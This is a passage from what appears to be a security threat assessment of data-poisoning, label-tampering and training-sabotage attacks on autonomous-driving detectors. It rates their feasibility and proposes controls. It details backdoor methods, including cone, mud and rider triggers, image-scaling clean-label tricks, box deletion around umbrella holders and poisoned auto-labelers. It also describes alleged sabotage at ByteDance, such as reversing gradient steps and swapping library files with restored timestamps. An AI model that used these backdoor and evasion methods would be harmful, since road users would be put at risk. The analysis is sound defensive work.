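|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

Averaged over all the doses, the error ranged from 18.5° for UltraFast to 25.7° for LaneATT. Without the cones, the backdoored models were about as accurate as the clean ones. Twenty poisoned images, or 0.55% of the set, caused most of the error, and five times as many added very little for three of the four models.

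This version of the attack relies on wrong labels, which a careful reviewer could notice. Han and colleagues also built one with labels that look right, using images that change when software scales them down. At full size, a reviewer sees a right-hand bend, no cones, and lane markings that match. The shrunken copy shows a left-hand bend with the cones but keeps the right-hand label. This method produced errors of 21.3° to 34.9°. The attacker has to know how the developer's software shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane models the team checked used one of two common scaling methods, and an attacker could prepare images for each.

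The team then tested the backdoor on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the smaller vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. The team presents these drives as pictures and videos, which are good evidence that the attack can work outdoors but weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

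The most important detail for a fleet rating is that the team planted the backdoor by editing images on a computer and used cones on a real road only to trigger it. They assumed the attacker was a dishonest data vendor or annotation company. They did not test poisoning a fleet's recordings by placing cones where a recording car would pass.

### Later experiments on driving models

Later triggers look more natural. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the cones with patches of mud on the road or the lens, and the exact shape of the mud doesn't matter. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the carmaker Changan, uses an image generator to paint mud or a small cone into the part of the road the model is most sensitive to.

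The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images. One version of the attack aimed to make the model place every lane 60 pixels to the side. The success rate, meaning the share of lane points that ended up where the attacker wanted them, was 74% on edited test images and 57% on 100 photographs of real cones, which the team took by day and night on four closed roads. That is a serious failure rate for a lane detector, but the attacker had the original training set and knew which model the victim would use. A person at the roadside would have far less access and knowledge.

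Other experiments target models that plan as well as perceive. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with triggers in several languages to attack driving models that handle both images and text. The attack's average success rate is 90%, even when only 2.5% of the training data is poisoned. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern in how other cars drive around the victim, rather than an object.

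Attackers who use a driving pattern as the trigger could stage it without leaving anything behind on the road. However, when the researchers added only the pattern to the training data, the model misbehaved in many situations where it shouldn't have. They had to add counterexamples before the backdoor responded only to the exact pattern. Attackers limited to staging would have to perform the counterexamples in traffic too.

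In *BadDreamer*, the most important 2026 experiment for fleets, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few frames of a drive so that a planning module can steer accordingly. Each training example had eight frames from a front camera, four as input and four for the model to predict. In 5% of the examples, about 1,400 of 28,130, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that this rider disappears.

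In test scenes where the rider appeared in all four visible frames, the rider was missing from the whole predicted future 92.5% of the time. The planning module, which was trained on clean data, planned to continue when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of cases. Both failures occurred together in 86.2%. These figures come from predicted paths rather than moving cars, but they show an error spreading from one model to another that nobody had tampered with.

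A world model has no human labels, because the correct answer for each example is the rest of the recording. Whoever can edit the recordings therefore also controls the answers, and there is no labeling stage where someone might notice a problem. But these examples would be very hard to stage, because a real rider in plain view on an open road is still there a moment later.

The pedestrian detector does use human labels, so a poisoned recording has to work even when it is labeled correctly. *Mirage* (2026) covers such clean-label attacks on LiDAR (laser scanner) object detectors and describes them as harder to carry out than attacks with wrong labels.

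### Rating staged objects on collection routes

In the running example's attack path through the data collection fleet, the attacker leaves bags with the printed pattern along empty roads. The rating below is illustrative, like every rating for this detector.

| Factor | Level and points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 6 months: 17 | The attacker has to develop a method, then wait until the cars have recorded the bags often enough |
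| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Han, Liao, Shuai and their colleagues edited files, so there is no recipe from them for doing it with real objects |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Anyone can watch test cars, but how the company selects footage is something it shares only with partners |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | The roads are public, but cars pass only now and then, and people pick up bags |
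| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Printed bags |

The sum is 30, which makes the feasibility very low. With a severe impact, the risk value is 2.

Most of the uncertainty is in the elapsed time. The smallest dose in the lane experiment, 0.55%, would be about 5,500 images in a training set of a million. One pass by a recording car may contribute only one of them, as in TuSimple, where only the last frame of each 20-frame clip has labels. But the experiments don't show whether a larger training set needs the same share of poisoned images or just the same number. If a few dozen good poisoned images were enough for a training set of any size, an attacker might finish within a month. Elapsed time would then score 4 instead of 17, lowering the total to 17, and the path would have medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

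There is no good evidence for that yet, and the few dozen images in the lane experiment had wrong labels, which staging can't produce. A very low rating is therefore reasonable. It may even overstate the attacker's chances, because the points measure effort and no one has shown that any amount of effort would be enough.

An owner who stages scenes for their own car has unlimited access to it, so the window of opportunity scores 0. The attack potential values still add up to 26, which makes the attack feasibility very low. One car also provides only a tiny part of the recordings, and the selection program may not keep any from that car.

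### The Cariad exposure

Cariad is the Volkswagen group's software company. In late 2024 the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German association of hackers, told it that data from the group's electric cars was open to outsiders. Two speakers presented the details at the club's annual congress. According to Flüpke and Kreil, in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, the data came in three sets:

- more than 15 million records with a vehicle's identification number, model, year, country and user ID
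- more than 600,000 records with a customer's name and email address, and in some cases a date of birth, phone number or home address
- 9.5 terabytes of status messages from cars, including where they were

The status messages covered 807,357 vehicles and included information on batteries, charging and warning lights. The coordinates were accurate to about 10 centimeters for 468,721 of the vehicles and to about 10 kilometers for the rest. These were telemetry records, not camera recordings, and nobody has reported that a driving model was trained on them. But according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, Cariad said it collected the data to improve batteries and their software. Much like the clips in the running example, this was development data from a customer fleet, held in cloud storage.

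The cause was a copy of a program's working memory that anyone could download. Heise online reports that the copy contained the credentials for the Amazon cloud storage that held the status messages. Steevens, in *Comment on the VW data breach*, adds that it contained secrets for the group's identity service, which gave access to the vehicle and customer records. Volkswagen told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that getting in had required a very complex, multi-stage process. Flüpke and Kreil make fun of this claim in their slides, and they have a point, since many security testers use the tools they list.

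It is less certain how long the data was open. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), a news agency report, says "for months". Jennings, in *VW Cars Leak Private Data of 800,000*, gives about six months, but this is a blog roundup and weak evidence. The records go back to 2022, but that doesn't show when they became accessible. It is clearer when the exposure ended. According to CyberInsider's *VW suffers major breach exposing location of 800000 electric vehicles*, the CCC alerted Cariad on November 26, 2024, and Cariad closed the gap the same day. This may slightly overstate the fix, because Flüpke and Kreil say Volkswagen forgot to deactivate one of the compromised passwords.

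The published accounts don't establish whether anyone could have changed the stored files as well as read them. SC Media reported Cariad's statement that the CCC had no way to access the cars, but that doesn't address the stored files. The keys came from a running program, so they presumably gave whatever rights that program had. A thief could probably have changed the files if the program also loaded new data or made backups, but not if it only read them. Testing this would have meant altering someone else's data, which a responsible hacker wouldn't do. The speakers also complained that people who look for such flaws face up to two years in prison under German law.

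It's also unclear whether others accessed the data. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, writes that the leak was fixed before attackers used it. Cariad said only, at the time, that it had no indication of access by third parties other than the CCC and that its analysis wasn't finished.

The case is good evidence that outsiders can obtain working keys to a car fleet's cloud storage, but it isn't evidence of poisoning. Read access could still help with staging, because an attacker could use the precise coordinates to find the roads the fleet uses most. Even if this reduced the staging path's knowledge score from 3 to 0, the sum would be 27 and the feasibility would stay very low.

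### Reported flaws in apps and cloud services

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analyzed 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software that others had reported between January 2022 and September 2024. External applications, which include mobile apps, web apps and cloud services, accounted for 36.2%, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, which sends data about the car to the manufacturer, for 14.8% (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

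The share of vulnerabilities in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled compared with the previous decade. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, reports that about 45% of the 413 vulnerabilities were rated high severity. Some were very basic. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, mentions passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

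These numbers are a reason to look closely at ingest storage, but they aren't a sound basis for its feasibility rating. They count reports, which depend on where researchers look and what companies disclose. Only 17 automotive vulnerabilities from the period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The category is also broad, and most of it is unrelated to training data. The count may also miss relevant problems, because the researchers started from the US National Vulnerability Database, which mostly lists flaws in widely used products. One company's configuration mistake, like Cariad's, usually doesn't get an entry.

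### Rating a write to ingest storage

In this path, the attacker steals a credential with write access to ingest storage and replaces or adds images. Annotators will label whatever they see, so they would draw a correct box around a visible pedestrian with the bag, and the detector would learn nothing harmful. The attacker would need something like the shrinking trick from the lane experiment, with an image that looks like an empty road to the annotator but shows a person with the bag once the training software has resized it. This requires control over individual pixels, so stolen write access is much more useful to the attacker than a bag on the pavement.

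The illustrative rating is:

| Factor | Level and points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | Methods for making the images are public, and a leaked key may take only days to find |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | A proficient attacker could find a key like Cariad's, but making the images takes an expert, and the most demanding step counts |
| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | The attacker has to know which stored files become training images and how the company prepares them |
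| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | The key works from anywhere until someone revokes it |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | An ordinary computer and rented computing time |

The sum is 18, so the feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4.

The Cariad case supports some of these levels. The forgotten password is a reason to rate the window of opportunity as easy, because even a company that knows about a leak may leave a credential working. The score for knowledge seems reasonable even though the secrets were in a public file, because someone who can access files may not know what they are for. Flüpke and Kreil had terabytes of data and could still only guess that they were looking at backups from a larger pool.

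If a leak also included documents that describe the training process, the knowledge score would fall to 0. The sum would then be 11, the feasibility high and the risk value 5. If the knowledge score stayed the same but the attacker needed five weeks instead of four, the time score would be 17, the sum 31 and the feasibility very low. A rating that changes this much over one week is unreliable. One month is the more careful assumption because an attacker can practice on public models long before stealing a key.

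This attack path requires a credential that permits writes. If the manufacturer is sure that a particular key is read-only, the path doesn't exist for that key, and the analysts can record that as a cybersecurity claim.

### Controls and the factors they change

For ingest storage, ordinary cloud security measures make a large difference to the illustrative rating:

| Control | Change in points | New sum | Feasibility and risk value |
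|---|---|---|---|
| Keys expire within hours | Window from easy to moderate: +3 | 21 | Low, 3 |
| Keys expire within hours and work only from the company's own network | Window from easy to difficult: +9 | 27 | Very low, 2 |
| Each car signs its recordings, and the pipeline rejects files without a valid signature | Equipment from standard to specialized, to extract a signing key from a car: +4 | 22 | Low, 3 |

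Signatures still work if someone steals a storage key. They have to cover the test fleet too, where staff handle the disks, or an attacker will pass off altered images as recordings from test drives. They don't help against staging, since the car would sign a staged scene like any other.

Searching the images for poison is less promising. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to find anomalies in their poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Another 50 rounds of training on clean data only reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 64%. Han and colleagues suggest randomly cropping or rotating images before shrinking them, which might spoil the hidden picture. They left testing this to future work, so it shouldn't earn any points until someone has tried it on the detector.

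The company could counter staging by keeping its routes secret or by limiting how many training images come from any one place. Secrecy would raise the score for knowledge, and a limit would raise the score for elapsed time. Neither would change the rating, which is already at the bottom of the scale. But a limit per place is easy to apply, and it would matter a great deal if someone published a method that needed only a few dozen staged images.

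## Labeling environments: a trusted annotator as attacker

Someone who poisons recordings has to get past the annotators, who would otherwise draw a correct box around every pedestrian. A malicious annotator can change the labels directly. In the running example, the annotator deletes the boxes around people who carry the patterned bag, using their own account and a tool made for changing labels.

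### Who can change a label

Suppose the manufacturer sends its images to a contractor with 200 annotators. A labeling model proposes boxes, annotators correct them, and reviewers check part of the work before delivery. Quite a few people, and one program, can then affect whether a pedestrian has a box:

| Who or what | Labels within reach |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Those in their own batches |
| Reviewer | Those in every batch they check, after the annotator has finished |
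| Administrator of the labeling platform | All of them, including labels that a reviewer has already accepted |
| Author of the labeling instructions | All of them indirectly, through rules such as which pedestrians to label |
| Labeling model | The proposed boxes for every image |
| The manufacturer's data engineers | All of them after delivery, for instance when converting file formats |

Annotators have the narrowest reach, but there are 200 of them, and the manufacturer has probably never met any.

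Weaknesses in real labeling supply chains can help an attacker avoid detection. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labeling for automated driving. One expert said the instructions didn't strictly define which pedestrians were relevant, so annotators interpreted them differently. An attacker who deletes a pedestrian's bounding box can therefore claim that the pedestrian seemed irrelevant. Another expert complained of 140-page instructions. Several said that records of who had decided what were weak, and one said that manually reviewing so much data isn't economically viable.

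The interviews were about unintentional mistakes, and 20 people are too few to establish how common each problem is. But the practitioners who checked the results considered systematic mislabeling one of the most damaging errors, because a model learns a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. An attack through labels is a deliberate systematic error, and it can look like an accident because annotators also make consistent mistakes on particular subsets of the data, such as the red cars one interviewee mentioned.

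### BadNets and the stop signs

The classic experiment with false labels on road scenes is nearly ten years old. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of training images and pasted a mark the size of a sticky note onto the lower part of the sign. They then relabeled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a detector on the result. The mark was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower:

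| Training data | Average accuracy, no marks | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no marks | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy fell by less than a point for the square and rose slightly for the flower, so both detectors would have passed an ordinary release test. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, and a test that reported accuracy by sign type might have caught this. The team also put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office. In the single photograph they tested, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

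Gu and colleagues don't say what share of the traffic sign images they poisoned. In their companion experiment on handwritten digits, the attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training data, and later attacks need a far smaller share.

They also tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining for another task. They retrained the final layers of a backdoored US detector on clean images of Swedish signs, which have five categories instead of three. The new detector correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for an honestly trained one. On marked signs, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the honest detector. The original misreading of stop signs didn't carry over, but the mark still made the detector less accurate. When the team made the connections to the neurons that respond to the mark 20 times stronger, accuracy fell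 to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on unmarked ones.

The attacker in the BadNets experiment was a company that trains models for others, and it could edit both images and labels. A contractor that returns only labels couldn't have pasted the marks onto the images. BadNets showed that a detector can learn a false rule alongside the true ones, but not how much an attacker can do by changing labels alone.

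### Attacks that change only labels

*BadDet+* (2026) describes the real-world effect of earlier detector backdoors as limited and notes that researchers had tested triggers only in fixed positions. The two main types of backdoor make the detector either misclassify an object or miss it. In the running example, the attacker deletes boxes to try to make the detector miss objects.

The experiment closest to the running example is in *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Its trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. A person and an umbrella count as a match if the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the sides of the person's box lie between the umbrella's left and right edges. A short program can find these pairs because the labels already contain the coordinates. Of 118,287 images of everyday scenes, 1,779 (1.5%) contained a match.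 The researchers deleted the boxes around those people without changing any pixels, then retrained two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8.

They then filmed people with umbrellas in varying light, at different angles and at distances of up to 17 meters. YOLOv3 missed the person in 99.7% of frames and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. When the people moved the umbrella within the limits of the rule, both figures stayed above 95%. With the umbrella outside those limits, the detectors missed the person in 0.5% and 1.6% of frames. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

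These are strong results for a label-only attack, but they come from a phone camera, not a car. A car at 50 km/h covers 17 meters in about 1.2 seconds, and emergency braking should usually begin earlier than that. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack would also hide the person at 40 meters.

A lone annotator would also have more trouble than the researchers did. Zhao and colleagues could relabel every matching image in the dataset, and in a related test their attack became reliable only once more than 0.9% of the images were poisoned. In a training set of a million images, that would be 9,000 images showing the bag. If the bag is that common, most of those images will go to other annotators, whose correct boxes will train the detector to recognize people with the bag as pedestrians. One annotator might handle most of the images of a rare bag, but there may be too few of them. Zhao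 and colleagues didn't test relabeling only some of the matching images.

An attacker with access to all the labels can also make a model respond to a trigger that need not appear in any training image. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced such an attack, called FLIP. The attacker first trains models on a privately poisoned copy of the data, with triggers pasted in, and records how their parameters change. The attacker then searches for wrong labels on the original images that would change a new model's parameters in a similar way. On a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, changing 1,500 labels (3%) caused the trained model to put 99.7% of the targeted pictures into the attacker's chosen class when they carried the trigger. The model's ordinary accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

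That trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, so an attacker couldn't reproduce it by printing it on a bag. Dey and Islam got only 32.4% with a small patch in the corner, compared with the 99.9% originally reported for the attack. FLIP also requires the attacker to pick the best 1,500 labels from the entire training set, which an administrator of the labeling platform could do but an annotator with a few batches couldn't.

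### Automatic labeling

A compromised labeling model can affect the labels of every image it processes. An open-vocabulary detector, which finds whatever objects the user names in words, is an obvious choice for labeling. Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, planted backdoors in one such detector, Grounding DINO. In their scenario, a customer has a few hundred labeled images and pays another company to adapt the public model to them. That company leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of learned inputs, which improve the model on the customer's images but also make it miss objects with a certain patch. Raj and Arora didn't use the compromised model to label a training set, so their work covers only the first half of the attack.

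Knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", provides some evidence about the other half. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with different backdoors and used them to teach students on clean images. Backdoors with pasted triggers worked almost every time in the teacher but at most 1% of the time in the student, which had never seen the trigger. They then chose patterns that already occurred in many ordinary images and changed only the labels of those images. These backdoors worked in the student 95% to 99% of the time.

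For the pedestrian detector, this suggests that a fashionable print is more dangerous than one designed for the attack. A labeling model that omits the boxes for people with a common bag will do so in thousands of real recordings, and the detector will learn from the omissions. If nobody in the recordings carries the bag, the labeling model cannot pass the backdoor on. The comparison is imperfect because the students copied the teacher's full set of probabilities, while a detector would learn from finished boxes that people may have corrected.

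Annotators may not correct many of the automatic labels, though. One expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that annotators trusted the labels too much and simply approved them. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that a clean teacher model passes on a backdoor if someone has manipulated the images it labels, so even a sound labeling model can't make up for poisoned recordings.

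### What review catches

Reviewers usually look at a random sample, which works well for common errors. Suppose the attacker has deleted boxes in 100 of a million training images, and a reviewer checks 1,000 images chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one altered image is

1 − (1 − 100/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. The sample therefore misses the attack completely nine times out of ten, even if the reviewer never overlooks a missing box.

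At the 1.5% dose used in the umbrella experiment, the same sample would contain about 15 altered images. The reviewer would almost certainly see some of them but might not suspect an attack. An interviewee in the study by Saeeda and colleagues mentioned a target of 95% accuracy. If that target allows errors in 5% of images, a sample of 1,000 can contain 50 faulty images and still pass. A contractor whose sample had 30 honest mistakes and 15 deliberate ones would be within that limit. To recognize the attack, the reviewer would have to notice that many of the people missing from the labels carry the same bag, which an error count does not show.

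Using a separate model to choose which labels to check is more promising. Dey and Islam tested how well the same simple check finds false labels when it uses different networks' internal representations of the images. They scored it by how often it ranks a false label as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In one test, the score was 0.546 with a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with a public network that had not been trained on them. A model that has learned the false rule from poisoned labels is therefore poorly suited to finding them.

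The manufacturer could apply this by running a pedestrian detector from an unrelated source over all the images and listing every person it finds who has no box. The detector shouldn't be the model that proposed the boxes or an earlier version of the company's own detector, which may have learned from the same annotators. Dey and Islam worked with whole-image labels, so someone still has to test the idea on boxes. They also warn that a high detection score doesn't guarantee a safe model. In three of their four test cases, about a quarter of the attack survived after their best audit removed the suspicious images.

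### Incidents at labeling companies

The reported incidents at labeling companies involve exposed information, and none shows that anyone altered labels. In June 2025, the press reported that documents at Scale AI, one of the largest labeling companies, were openly accessible. Project documents are useful to an attacker because they can contain the labeling rules. Outsiders who can also edit them could change a rule so that honest annotators produce the wrong labels.

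A more serious case followed in 2026 at Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library, and Mercor was among the companies affected. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach exposed customers' training methods as well as personal data, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, and the exposed material included contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*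 (2026).

The Mercor case shows that a labeling contractor can be compromised through a library that neither it nor its customers wrote. The case isn't about driving data, since Mercor's best-known customers build language models.

The best example of insiders misusing driving data comes from Tesla. Between 2019 and 2022, groups of employees privately shared images and videos from customers' cars over an internal messaging system, according to nine former employees quoted in The Star's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (2023). This was a breach of confidentiality, and nobody has suggested that they changed labels. But it went on for years among people with legitimate access, which is a good reason to treat the trusted insider as a realistic attacker.

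The lack of known label attacks is weak reassurance, because a company that doesn't record who changed each label would find it very hard to tell an attack from carelessness.

### Rating the labeling paths

The table gives two illustrative ratings for the running example. In the first, an annotator works alone and can choose images from a queue. In the second, the contractor assigns images at random, and two people label each one without seeing the other's work. A third person resolves any disagreement.

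| Factor | Annotator acting alone | With double labeling and random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 24 |
| Feasibility | High | Low |
| Risk value, with severe impact | 5 | 3 |

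Deleting a box takes seconds, so the annotator spends most of the month waiting for images that show the bag. They don't need to program anything, but they must understand that the deletions have to be consistent. Working alone, they need to know only the labeling rules, which the manufacturer and contractor share. With the controls in place, they also need to know how the contractor assigns images and settles disagreements, which the contractor can keep confidential. The controls restrict the window of opportunity most, because the annotator can no longer choose images, and a deletion survives only if the other annotator misses the same person or the third one sides with the attacker.

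The high rating assumes that a month of deletions is enough. If the attacker needed five weeks, elapsed time would score 17, the sum would be 24 and the feasibility would be low even without the controls. The umbrella experiment suggests that a large training set might need far more deletions than one annotator can make in a month, but Han and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned images in their small lane dataset. High is the cautious rating until someone tests partial relabeling on a large set, and the manufacturer can reduce the risk without waiting for that test.

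Random assignment also makes collusion difficult. With 200 annotators there are 19,900 possible pairs, so two accomplices would share only about one image in 19,900. But the two annotators of an image also have to work independently. If both start from boxes drawn by the labeling model and approve them, the model has in effect labeled the image alone. At least one of them should therefore start from an image without boxes.

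A leak could undo some of the benefit. If the contractor's assignment rules became public, the knowledge score would fall only from 7 to 3, because the labeling rules would still be restricted. The sum would be 20, and the feasibility would stay low. If the labeling rules became public too, the knowledge score would be 0 and the sum 17, which would make the feasibility medium and the risk value 4.

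Double labeling doesn't stop an administrator from editing labels after both annotators have finished. This attack would score about as low as one by the annotator working alone, so it would keep the whole labeling environment at high feasibility. The manufacturer can block it by computing a digital fingerprint of each label when the annotators agree and rejecting any label that no longer matches. The manufacturer has to do this on its own systems, or the administrator could replace the fingerprint too.

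Suppose an attacker at the company that adapts the labeling model compromises it. An illustrative rating is 4 points for up to a month of work with published methods, 6 for an expert, 3 for restricted knowledge of the images and label categories, 1 for easy access during the job and 0 for equipment. The total is 14, so the feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4. This attack is harder than deleting boxes by hand, but it would affect far more images if it succeeded.

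### What to require of the contractor

These controls only work if the contractor has to apply them, and the interface agreement under clause 7 is the place to say so. For the pedestrian detector, it should require the contractor to:

- give every annotator, reviewer and administrator a personal account, and log each change to a label with the account, the time and the old and new values
- send those logs to the manufacturer, which keeps them for as long as any car uses a model trained on the labels
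- assign images at random and have two people label every pedestrian image independently, at least one of them without automatic boxes
- name the labeling model, its version and whoever adapted it, and ask before changing any of them
- treat the labeling instructions as controlled documents that only named people can edit
- report security incidents within two working days, including incidents at its software suppliers and leaks that seem to involve only documents
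- accept hidden test images from the manufacturer, some showing people with unusual bags, clothes or umbrellas
- impose the same terms on subcontractors

Double labeling will be the hardest to negotiate, since it roughly doubles the cost of labeling. A manufacturer that can't afford it for every image could limit it to those in which an independent detector finds a pedestrian. That would weaken protection for people the detector misses, so the TARA should record the limit.

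The logs should record changes to labels and nothing else on the annotator's computer. More intrusive records can be exposed, as screenshots were at Mercor, and Scale AI has been accused of spying on the people who train AI systems (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?*, 2026). An investigator tracing a deleted box needs to know which account deleted it and when, and a screenshot adds very little to that.

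## Training clusters: insider sabotage and exposed control software

A detector can be faulty even when the recordings and labels are correct, because the training code can ignore them. In the running example, someone with access to the training cluster changes the code so that it drops the boxes around people with the patterned bag when it loads the images. The stored labels are unchanged, and the contractor's logs contain nothing unusual.

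Suppose the pedestrian team shares its cluster of a few hundred machines with the lane detection and driver monitoring teams. About 60 engineers and interns can submit jobs (programs for the cluster to run), and control software divides each job among the machines. The attacker could be one of those 60 people, or an outsider who reaches control software that doesn't require a password. The best-known case of each kind comes from outside the car industry, but companies that develop driving systems train their models in much the same way.

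### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, after rumors had spread on Chinese social media, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with its model training. It had dismissed the intern that August, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. According to the rumors, the attack had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, and had cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated and said that no commercial project had suffered, according to TechNode (2024). The $10 million figure in the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) is therefore unreliable.

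ByteDance gave more detail in an internal notice that November, described in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the notice, the intern wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024). The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

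That month Tian gave his own account on a podcast. Within a day, former colleagues published a long report that contradicted it.

| Account | Duration | Actions | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June to July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to disrupt training | A research project |
| Tian | About ten days, roughly five times | Ran a program, written with GPT, that froze or stopped jobs | One intern who, he says, was stopping other people's jobs |
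| Former colleagues | March to July 30, 2024 | Altered model weights, library files and training code | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |

The colleagues' account is the most detailed, but it comes from one side of a dispute that is still in court, and Tian had not answered it in detail by mid-October. Reporters at 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. This supports their claim to have been there but does not confirm their account of what happened. Still, nobody disputes that an intern used his access to disrupt a colleague's training jobs.

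### Altered weights and libraries

According to the colleagues, the trouble began with LlamaGen, a small image generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. It used a public language model, T5, to process text and kept a copy in a shared folder. Training kept failing until the project's lead downloaded T5 again. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) reports that someone had altered the shared copy, which would have made training fail even if the project's own code had no flaws.

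The colleagues say the video generation project Goku had similar problems from April. The same code sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, and developers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause. They caught Tian in the act on July 30, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

The colleagues also list files that they say they found in his personal folder. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion piece, explains what the files did. Training normally moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

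θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

∇L is the slope of the average loss L, and η sets the step size. One file reversed the direction of the step, in effect replacing the minus sign with a plus, so the model got worse with each step. Another doubled the step size while the logs showed normal values. A third occasionally made one machine skip its synchronization with the others, which froze the whole job.

The change to the shuffling was probably the most useful for avoiding detection. Developers usually shuffle training data from a fixed starting number, so that they can repeat a failed run exactly and see where it went wrong. The altered code used the current time instead, so the order changed on every run.

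The colleagues also allege that scripts used administrator rights to replace files in PyTorch, a widely used training library, and then restored the files' dates and permissions. A compromised library is hard to find by reviewing a team's own code, because that code hasn't changed. Searching for recently modified files wouldn't help if the dates had been restored, but comparing each file's cryptographic hash with that of the official release would reveal the change.

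An attacker can also compromise a library before a company downloads it, as happened with LiteLLM in the Mercor breach. For the pedestrian detector, code that nobody on the team wrote would likewise run with access to every image and label.

The colleagues allege that there was a hidden way to run commands remotely from the shared disk. Someone with that kind of access could have tried to plant a backdoor, but the colleagues don't allege that any model learned to misbehave on a trigger.

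### ShadowRay and the dispute over Ray

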